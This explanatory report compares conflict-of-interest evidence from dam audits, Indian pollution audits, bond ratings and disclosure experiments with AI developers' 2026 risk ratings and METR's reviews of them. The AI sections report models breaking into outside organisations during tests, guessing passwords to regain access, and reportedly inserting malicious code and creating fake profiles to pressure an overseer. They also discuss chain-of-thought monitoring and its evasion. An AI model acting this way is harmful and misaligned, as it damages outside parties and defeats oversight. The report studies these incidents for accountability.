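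By early 2020, fewer than half of the 727 companies contacted had replied, though many had no tailings dams and most of the largest miners replied. A public database now holds the replies for about 1,900 of the more than 8,000 tailings dams thought to exist worldwide. In 2021 Daniel Franks and colleagues analysed 1,743 of the dams in the database and found that companies reported a past stability problem at about one in ten, and more often at upstream dams. Companies that reply probably have better dams than those that refuse, so the true share may be higher.

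The Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management followed in August 2020. The United Nations Environment Programme, a network of investors, and the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an industry association, convened the group that wrote it. Its 77 requirements cover how companies design, run and close their dams, and also what they tell the public. For each dam, a company must publish:

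- how severe the consequences of a failure would be
- a summary of its risk assessment
- the important findings of its annual performance reviews and independent reviews, and what it is doing about them
- a summary of its emergency plan

The standard doesn't require a numerical failure probability either. Its consequence classes describe how many people a collapse could kill, so a dam in the "extreme" class can still be very unlikely to fail. Some objections to publishing a number are reasonable, since estimates for a single dam are rough and a company that expects to publish one may pressure its engineers to lower it. But Vale was already using such a number to rank its dams. A rule requiring companies to publish their internal limit and list the dams that exceeded it would have revealed the problem at Brumadinho without a new estimate.

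The standard is also meant to reduce commercial pressure on engineers. A senior executive must choose the engineer responsible for each dam, and the purchasing department can only advise. The most dangerous dams must also have a board of independent reviewers, though the mining company still pays both the engineers and the reviewers.

Compliance with the standard is voluntary outside the ICMM, and many smaller companies have not committed to it. The ICMM's roughly two dozen members, including Vale, promised to meet the standard at their most dangerous dams by August 2023 and at the rest by August 2025, but some missed the deadlines at individual dams. Members can assess their own compliance but must periodically bring in outside assessors. A separate institute, set up in 2025, is meant to oversee independent audits across the industry.

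## Experiments on who pays the auditor and on admitting a conflict

Brumadinho suggests that it is dangerous for a company to pay the engineers who certify its dams, but one disaster can't show how much the payment itself distorts their reports. Researchers have measured this distortion directly among pollution auditors in India, and a credit rating agency provided a rougher test when it changed whom it charged. Laboratory experiments have tested a cheaper remedy, in which advisers keep their conflict of interest but disclose it.

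### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat set up a system of private environmental audits. A plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. The safeguards included a limit of three years in a row for an audit firm at the same plant, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

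Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the new system in 2009 and 2010, while the rest kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
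2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

An auditor who invented ten sets of readings would have had about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them checked.

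Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but in the repeat measurements, 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. If the plants had really been aiming for that range to save money, the repeat readings would have clustered there too. Chubu's earthquake figures were also just under an existing standard.

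Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new system, so better auditors don't explain the difference. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings directly with the repeat measurements, the result pointed the same way but was less certain (p = 0.12), because there were far fewer readings to compare.

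The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Part of the average effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

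The Gujarat regulator's power to punish plants probably mattered a lot, because truthful reports would have given plants much less reason to clean up if nobody had acted on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about 10% of the plants, and it kept its harshest penalties for those far above the limits.

### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each separately. They have some weaker evidence about two of the individual changes. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, but did not jump at the other plants. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, apparently because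 they realised those readings might be checked too.

The higher fee alone probably doesn't explain the change in reporting. An audit firm that earned more from the new system had the extra money whichever plant it was auditing, yet it reported differently under the two systems. The researchers also estimate that taking proper readings cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

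The experiment tested random assignment, the central fund and the checks together, so it cannot show the effect of each. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, a well-paid auditor could still take money from the plant on the side. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with checks. This is plausible, and it means the experiment offers little support for a reform that copies only one part. The tailings standard falls well short of Gujarat's reform, because the mining company still chooses and pays the engineer.

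Pollution is also unusually easy to check, since a second person can measure the same chimney ten days later. Nobody can measure a dam's annual chance of collapse, but a second engineer can recalculate its factor of safety, and a regulator can run its own earthquake simulations. So random checks could still cover much of the work behind an estimate.

### A rating agency changes its customers

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, so it is a risk estimate too. In 1974 Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging the investors who used its ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same change in 1970, as Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) explain in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*. Between 1970 and 1974, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

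In the published study, Jiang and colleagues used Moody's rating of each bond as the benchmark. While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where it had the most to gain from being generous. Other explanations fit these results less well, because an improving economy should have affected both agencies' ratings, and a general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected safer bonds too.

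The comparison doesn't show which ratings were right. S&P may have been too strict when investors paid, and Moody's already had the conflict that S&P was about to acquire. Griffin and Tang, whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, found that inside one rating agency, the team that monitored complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

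Charging investors doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors want generous ratings because regulations let them hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Gujarat's central fund avoided this problem because nobody who wanted a particular reading controlled the money.

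### The coin jars

Changing who pays the auditor is difficult, and most rules require much less. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that nearly all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. The usual theory is that people who know about a conflict will be more skeptical of the advice.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that admitting a conflict can make things worse. Their evidence was an experiment that Cain describes in his doctoral dissertation of the same title. Some of the 147 students who took part advised the others on the value of six jars of coins. An adviser examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator then read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value.

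Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse one, and nothing if they were more than $5 out. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale for the estimator's accuracy. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. For some of these advisers, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid. Every adviser also wrote down a private estimate and could earn up to $2 for its accuracy, so Cain could compare each adviser's private estimate with the suggestion.

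| Average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated their private estimates by an average of $3.32 when their conflict was hidden and $7.10 when it was disclosed. Estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice after a disclosure, but the advice had risen by $4. The estimators' guesses rose by $1.33, which could be due to chance. The evidence that their errors increased was stronger (p < 0.01), and the evidence that their earnings fell was borderline (p = 0.052).

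One flaw in the experiment was that students generally undervalued the coins, so an exaggerated suggestion could bring an estimator closer to the truth. The average guess under a disclosed conflict almost exactly matched the jars' average value of $18.16, and the errors were large only because individual guesses were far too high or far too low. Cain therefore recalculated the errors as if each jar were worth what advisers without a conflict had privately thought. Disclosure still increased the average error, from $4.52 to $6.20.

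### Why a warning can backfire

Cain and his colleagues proposed that disclosure gives advisers a moral licence. Most advisers feel some duty to the person they are advising but may feel less guilty about exaggerating once that person has been warned. A more calculating adviser might exaggerate further because he expects the listener to discount what he says. Either motive would produce the pattern in the coin-jar results, so that experiment can't distinguish between them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both motives in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

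Listeners discount an adviser's estimate too little, because they don't know how much that adviser has skewed it and because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In an unpublished experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after showing them an answer that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students that whoever suggested the answer wanted to push them in a particular direction. The warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still followed the suggestions.

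*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) replicated the main result with a better task. Each of 97 advisers knew that 409 of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in, while the listener could see only nine of the 900. Advisers earned more if the listener guessed too high. Their advice averaged 29 dots too high when the conflict was hidden and 92 too high when it was disclosed. Listeners reported less trust in the advice after a disclosure, but on average they didn't discount it at all. Their guesses averaged 100 dots too high, compared with 14 without a disclosure.

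One possible reason is social pressure. Sah and Loewenstein cite other experiments in which disclosure reduced trust in the advice but made people feel more pressure to follow it. That pressure was probably weaker here, though, because the participants were anonymous and never met.

### Conflicts that an adviser can refuse

None of these advisers could avoid the conflict, but Sah and Loewenstein let 101 new advisers choose between earning $5 if the listener guessed accurately and $10 if the listener guessed at least 100 dots too high. When the choice would stay secret, 63% chose the $10 option, compared with 33% when the listener would learn of the choice. With disclosure, average advice fell from 62 dots too high to 8, and the share of listeners who guessed within 10 dots of the right answer rose from 14% to 35%.

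In a third experiment, with 248 advisers, 39% accepted the conflict when there was no disclosure, 16% when disclosure was mandatory, and 24% when it was voluntary. Every adviser in the voluntary group who refused the conflict told the listener. The experimenters made voluntary disclosure more effective by telling listeners when an adviser had not disclosed. In ordinary life, people often don't notice that a disclosure is missing. Sah and Loewenstein cite research showing that films released without press screenings earn more than films with bad reviews.

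These results are consistent with the coin-jar experiment, because disclosure helped by persuading many advisers to refuse the conflict, and those who accepted it still gave badly inflated advice. An operator can't refuse its basic conflict. NASA, for example, could hardly have stopped depending on the Shuttle. Outside reviewers have more choice. TÜV SÜD could have turned down Vale's other contracts, and a reviewer of an AI developer can refuse terms that make it dependent on the company.

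### Replies and later experiments

Other experiments suggest that the effect of disclosure depends on the setting. Robertson's *Biased Advice* (2010) replicated and extended the coin-jar study, and found that disclosure could help listeners when the adviser knew only a little more than they did, but could harm them when the adviser knew much more. It could also harm them when a conflicted adviser gave unbiased advice, presumably because they discounted good information. Disclosure improved results when unbiased advisers were also available, and access to an unbiased adviser mattered more than anything else in the study, but people were poor judges of when they needed one.

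A nuclear utility knows far more about its plant's risks than its neighbours do. Judging by Robertson's results, just telling the neighbours that the utility has a conflict of interest would probably not help them much, but a second estimate from someone without that conflict could help them a great deal.

Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used a coin-jar experiment to study whether advisers behave better when they care about their reputations. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make the conflict-of-interest problem worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. People living below a dam can't choose a different operator, so competition offers them little protection.

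Some researchers have reported that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harmful effects of disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the reply is reasonable, because NASA's managers may well have believed their estimate, and a listener watching for a liar can easily trust someone who is sincerely wrong.

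The original experiment also differs greatly from a real risk report. Its advisers were students playing for a few dollars, with no professional licence to lose. The experimenters announced the jars' true values in the last three rounds, but estimators did no better in those rounds. Three rounds may be too few to learn from, although the public gets even less feedback on estimates of rare disasters.

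### Disclosing a conflict, an estimate or the evidence

A disclosure rule can require an operator to reveal a conflict, an estimate or the evidence behind the estimate. At Brumadinho, the conflict was Vale's influence over its certifiers, the estimate was Vale's internal figure for the probability that the dam would fail, and the evidence included the safety-factor calculations.

The coin-jar and dot experiments tested only the disclosure of a conflict. Estimators in every group received an adviser's estimate, but none saw the adviser's private figure or got a better look at the jar. If they had seen both numbers, they could have compared the private figure of $16.95 with the advice of $24.16, although advisers who expected this would probably have raised the private figure too.

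In the bond-rating study, only who paid changed. The Gujarat experiment also changed who chose the auditor and who checked the evidence, but the regulator received the auditors' readings under both systems. After the first year, the regulator saw the repeat measurements only in summaries that didn't identify individual plants. The experiment therefore supports independent checking of the evidence but provides little information about the effect of publishing it.

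Sah and Loewenstein mention two examples closer to publishing an estimate. Carmakers improved their designs after rollover ratings became public, and Los Angeles restaurants became cleaner after they had to post hygiene grades. But government agencies produced the ratings and grades, so the examples don't show what happens when an operator has to publish its own estimate.

The coin-jar experiment is thus a weak argument against making operators publish their internal estimates or calculations, and a much stronger one against a rule that gives the public only the operator's preferred figure and a note about who paid for it.

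## AI developers: official risk ratings and the odds their own staff give

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gave a rating of "low" to the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour their developers didn't intend. Eight days later, the head of its alignment science team, which works on preventing such behaviour, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

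Anthropic's rating and its researcher's figure describe different things, whereas NASA's engineers and managers gave different figures for the same event. The gap at Anthropic means that the official rating leaves out most of what worries some of the company's own staff, but it doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest.

### What the companies publish

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish their own safety assessments. Anthropic releases a system card with each new model that describes its tests and how the model changes the company's view of the risk. It also publishes risk reports, in which it makes its case for how much catastrophic risk its models pose and gives an overall rating.

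Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous models, Anthropic looks at three main dangers. It reached these conclusions in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24:

- **Misalignment.** A model with access to sensitive systems might act in a way that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic called this risk "very low".
- **Chemical and biological weapons.** A model might help someone with basic scientific training make a known weapon. Anthropic called this risk "low but still not negligible" with its safeguards in place, and judged that Opus 5 couldn't replace the rare experts who could develop a new weapon.
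- **Automated research.** A model might replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers, including those who build AI. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its own.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rates its models' capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High" in an area such as cybersecurity if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September.

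Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels. A model that reaches one could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions.

A capability level, like a dam's consequence class, describes how severe the harm could be but not how likely it is. Anthropic's ratings are closer to a risk estimate because they also reflect the company's safeguards and how its models tend to behave.

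### What "very low" could mean

No leading developer appears to have published an official probability of catastrophe. Anthropic attached no number to its "very low" rating. The many numbers in the Opus 5 card measure the model's abilities and behaviour. For example, Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service improperly, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored during internal use. That could still be many cases, since 0.01% of 50 million responses is 5,000.

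Words that describe risk mean different things to different people. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When one of them later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. The UN's climate panel avoids this problem by giving its terms fixed ranges, so that "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%.

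Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also states its main claims in words rather than numbers. Anthropic argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely". It considers catastrophic harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

As a simplified example, suppose a disaster requires a model to be misaligned in this way, to be good at hiding it, and to get past the safeguards. One reader might take Anthropic's words to mean probabilities of 10%, 30% and 45% for these steps, which multiply to about 1.4%. Another might take them to mean 1%, 10% and 30%, which multiply to 0.03%. Both readings are reasonable, but the combined probabilities differ by a factor of 45.

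A rating in words is also almost impossible to check against what later happens. One accident was enough to discredit NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000, but after an AI disaster, a company that had called the risk low could still claim that it was right but unlucky.

Outsiders can't easily recalculate the ratings either, because they depend heavily on the company's own experience. Anthropic thought Opus 5 couldn't replace its researchers mainly because they had used it extensively and it didn't seem close. The company measures how much AI speeds up its research but publishes only some of the results, "for competitive reasons". It used to rely partly on a set of research tasks, since a model that failed them probably couldn't speed up research much. Opus 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but two, so Anthropic no longer counts the tasks as evidence of safety.

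In August Anthropic wrote that it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased system, Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer measured improvements in its models' abilities. The company deserves credit for admitting this, but if its models keep improving in ways the tests can't measure, the ratings will depend increasingly on the judgement of people who work for it.

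### The odds that people in the industry give

Executives and researchers are more willing to give numbers when they speak for themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to the Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Elon Musk, who also runs an AI developer, has put the risk as high as 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction.

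These odds are personal judgements, and they don't all describe the same event, since things could go very badly without killing everyone. Axios explains that inside a lab, a 10% estimate can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty". It would be a mistake to treat such a figure as a measurement.

The estimates became widely known in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The post, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length, drew more than 110 million views. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers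 chose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard them express fear in private.

The next day Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports. In a follow-up post he said he thought the risk from present models was low, as Anthropic had stated in its risk report. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI*.

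In City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the "unprecedented risks" of AI. The company pointed to its testing and scaling policy, and said it would support a lawful way for the whole industry to control the pace of releases. Anthropic did not confirm or dispute Hubinger's figure in this response.

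### How both statements can be true

Hubinger's estimate covers every developer over ten years, including AI systems nobody has built yet, while Anthropic's rating covers its own models as they are now. A risk that is tiny today can still add up to a large one if it grows fast enough.

Suppose that the risk of extinction from AI doubles every year for ten years, and that the yearly risks, as seen from today, add up to 10%. If the first year's risk is *r*, then

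$$r\,(1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512) = 1023\,r = 10\%$$

So *r*, the first year's risk, is about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. The yearly risk reaches about 0.16% in the fifth year and 5% in the tenth. If five developers contributed equally to the first year's risk, each one's share would be about 1 in 50,000, which it could honestly call very low.

In this example, the combined risk over the first five years is 0.3%. A company could correctly describe the risk as low in each of those years, with 97% of the ten-year risk still to come. People would learn almost nothing about the ten-year risk from five years without a disaster, because that outcome would be nearly certain whether the risk was 10% or zero.

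The two statements are compatible only if most of the risk comes later. If the risk were spread evenly, 10% over a decade would mean about 1% a year from the start. That is roughly the Shuttle engineers' estimate for a single flight, and few people would call a yearly risk of that size to everyone alive very low. Hubinger does expect most of the danger to come later, from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors until one is superintelligent. He also said this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

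Anthropic's ratings take some account of the future. Its definition of misalignment risk includes anything a present model does that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and it assesses automated research separately. But a model could behave perfectly while helping to build a successor that doesn't, so a low rating for the present model does little to show whether Anthropic should build that successor.

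Anthropic's method of comparing models can also make a gradual increase in risk easy to miss. It rated the misalignment risk from Opus 5 as very low largely because the model was no more capable overall than an earlier one, Claude Fable 5, and seemed no worse behaved. That is a sensible way to assess a small change, but small changes add up. In the doubling example, the risk rises by only 0.01 percentage points between the first year and the second, but by 2.5 points between the ninth and the tenth. A published forecast of the risk from the models a developer plans to build over the next several years would be much closer to an official version of Hubinger's estimate.

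### The rating before and after the breaches

The wording of Anthropic's misalignment risk rating had barely changed before events in the summer of 2026 tested the rating. In February Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April it rated the risk from a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models, and it kept that rating for Opus 5 in July.

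Readers had to check which risks each rating covered. In May, Anthropic (2026) described the catastrophic risks from Claude Opus 4.8 as "low", but that rating covered weapons and automated research as well as misalignment.

Anthropic then discovered that its models had broken into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, questioned the company about the breaches, and a follow-up letter from his office gives some of the dates.

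| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest breach takes place, and Anthropic doesn't notice |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses a similar failure |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins reviewing its test transcripts |
| July 24 | Anthropic rates misalignment risk "very low" in the Opus 5 card |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three breaches |
| August 14 | Anthropic raises the rating to "low" in its risk report |
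| September 1 | Anthropic keeps the "low" rating in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| September 22 | Anthropic keeps the "low" rating in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 |

In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said the new rating reflected "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It gave no new reason in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, where it wrote that its assessment remained low, as set out in August.

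The August report covered the period up to July 15, so Anthropic was revising its view of models it already had when it published the Opus 5 card. It changed its view because it had learned that it knew less about the models than it thought, not because they had become more dangerous in those three weeks.

Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5 card that its monitoring had found no malicious actions or attempts to evade oversight. That may well have been accurate, since it described Opus 5 in internal use and the breaches happened during tests. But the earliest breach had gone unnoticed for about three months, so finding nothing was weak evidence that nothing had happened. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. His conclusion is hard to test, but Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which supports it.

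The breaches also weakened one of the card's arguments. An early version of Opus 5, accidentally logged out of a service, had tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic did not consider occasional behaviour of this kind a significant risk, because the model was only trying to finish its task. But a model can do serious damage while trying to finish a task. An earlier letter from Rep. Casar's office describes findings that the UK's AI Security Institute published on August 4. While trying to solve one test, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 reportedly tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

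A more innocent explanation for at least one of the breaches is that the model was confused. Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. On this reading, it had no harmful goal, and isolating the tests better would fix much of the problem. Casar found it troubling that the model had reached a correct conclusion and then found reasons to disregard it.

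Anthropic acknowledges that its models sometimes detect when it is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Mythos 5, by contrast, did real harm because it mistook a real situation for a test.

Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" about two weeks after disclosing the breaches, and it explained why. Vale never told investors that the Brumadinho dam had exceeded its internal limit. Anthropic compares favourably, although its old rating would have been difficult to defend after it had disclosed the breaches. Neither rating has a number attached, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its estimate rose by a tenth or tenfold.

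METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Opus 5.5's effect on AI research before its release but did not assess the model's alignment.

### Playing the risk down or playing it up

Critics accuse AI developers both of understating the risk to keep selling their products and of overstating it to advertise them. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post as fear marketing because it came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing".

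Developers have a reason to play down the risk, because a high rating could delay a launch or require expensive safeguards. Marks named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep going despite their fears. Safety also helps sell the product. Anthropic advertised its best-ever results on an alignment test in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), alongside better performance and 40% lower running costs.

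But Anthropic has also published information that makes it look bad. Its August report revealed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, and downgraded the company's safety verdict from February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company had disclosed alarming information it could have kept to itself. His view of the report was moderately favourable, but it rested on an assumption readers can't check, that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

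AI developers also have a plausible motive to overstate the risk, since a technology that could end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth a great deal of money. But telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product seems unlikely to attract them. Coxon, who had left the company, also suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities, which would hurt every developer.

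People with a smaller financial stake in AI companies have also given substantial odds. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 5%. These researchers benefit if their field seems important, but most would gain nothing from a share sale at Anthropic.

Both charges could be partly right. A developer does best if customers think its present model is safe and investors think its future models will be enormously powerful. These interests can lead it to give a lower official risk rating and describe greater long-term risks without anyone lying. A sincere warning can also be good advertising, so evidence that a warning helped a company doesn't show that the company exaggerated it.

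The best evidence would be what people at the companies say in private. If staff gave higher odds in internal messages or an anonymous survey than they do in public, the companies would be playing the risk down, as Coxon alleges. Lower odds in private would suggest that the companies exaggerate the risk as advertising. The only public evidence so far is Coxon's account and Marks's remark about senior employees. Both suggest that the companies understate the risk, but they come from only two people and include no figures to compare.

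Costly decisions can also show how seriously a company takes a risk, since cancelling a profitable product loses more money than issuing a warning. Anthropic wrote in August that it had no current plans to release Model 2 outside the company. It could be giving up revenue for safety, but a company might also hold back a model because it is unfinished or too expensive to run. Using the model internally could still speed up the company's research.

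Developers could make their judgement easier to check by publishing odds for smaller, more frequent events. On July 24, for example, Anthropic could have given a probability that one of its models had already broken into an outside organisation, and the answer would have been public within a week. If a company made ten independent forecasts of 10% in a year and they were accurate, about one of the events should happen. Four or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so that result would be a strong sign that the company was underestimating the risks. Exaggerated odds would take longer to detect, because accurate forecasts would produce no events in about a third of such years.

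## How outsiders check AI developers' risk reports

Most of the evidence behind an AI developer's risk rating stays inside the company, so outsiders need the company's permission to check it. Since 2025 Anthropic has shown some of its evidence to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the nonprofit that also tested Claude Opus 5.5. METR has accepted Anthropic's overall rating each time, but not always for the reasons Anthropic gave.

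### The first review

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from Anthropic's summer 2025 models as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

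According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was not dangerously autonomous. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide an ability.

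One assumption concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Readers of the public version could not have found this mistake.

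METR's main disagreement was about the same weakness. It thought Opus 4 could in theory do simple misaligned reasoning without writing any of it down, so the tests might miss such reasoning. METR considered this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities, and agreed that the risk was low.

METR also compared the full report with the public version. It asked whether Anthropic's stated reasons for each redaction were true, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text affected METR's conclusions. It found the redactions small and justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described the kind of evidence it had removed about differences between its models, without giving the figures.

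The review still depended heavily on Anthropic's honesty. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model. It planned to check the company's checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but by publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was consistent with the answers. One interview might reveal a careless error, but a company that wanted to mislead METR could probably have done so.

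### Why the 2026 reviews have two versions

On February 11, 2026, Anthropic gave METR a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review, and Anthropic revised the report in response. METR then published a review of each version. It recommends the review of the original, because that review covers the report as METR first received it. The review of the revised report lists two fewer significant problems and six fewer minor ones.

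Publishing both the original draft and the revised version is a good idea. If METR published only the revised version, readers would see a fairly sound report but could not tell how much of it Anthropic had got right without help. The original draft is better evidence of how the company reasons when nobody outside is checking, which is the case for most of its decisions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of another redacted passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

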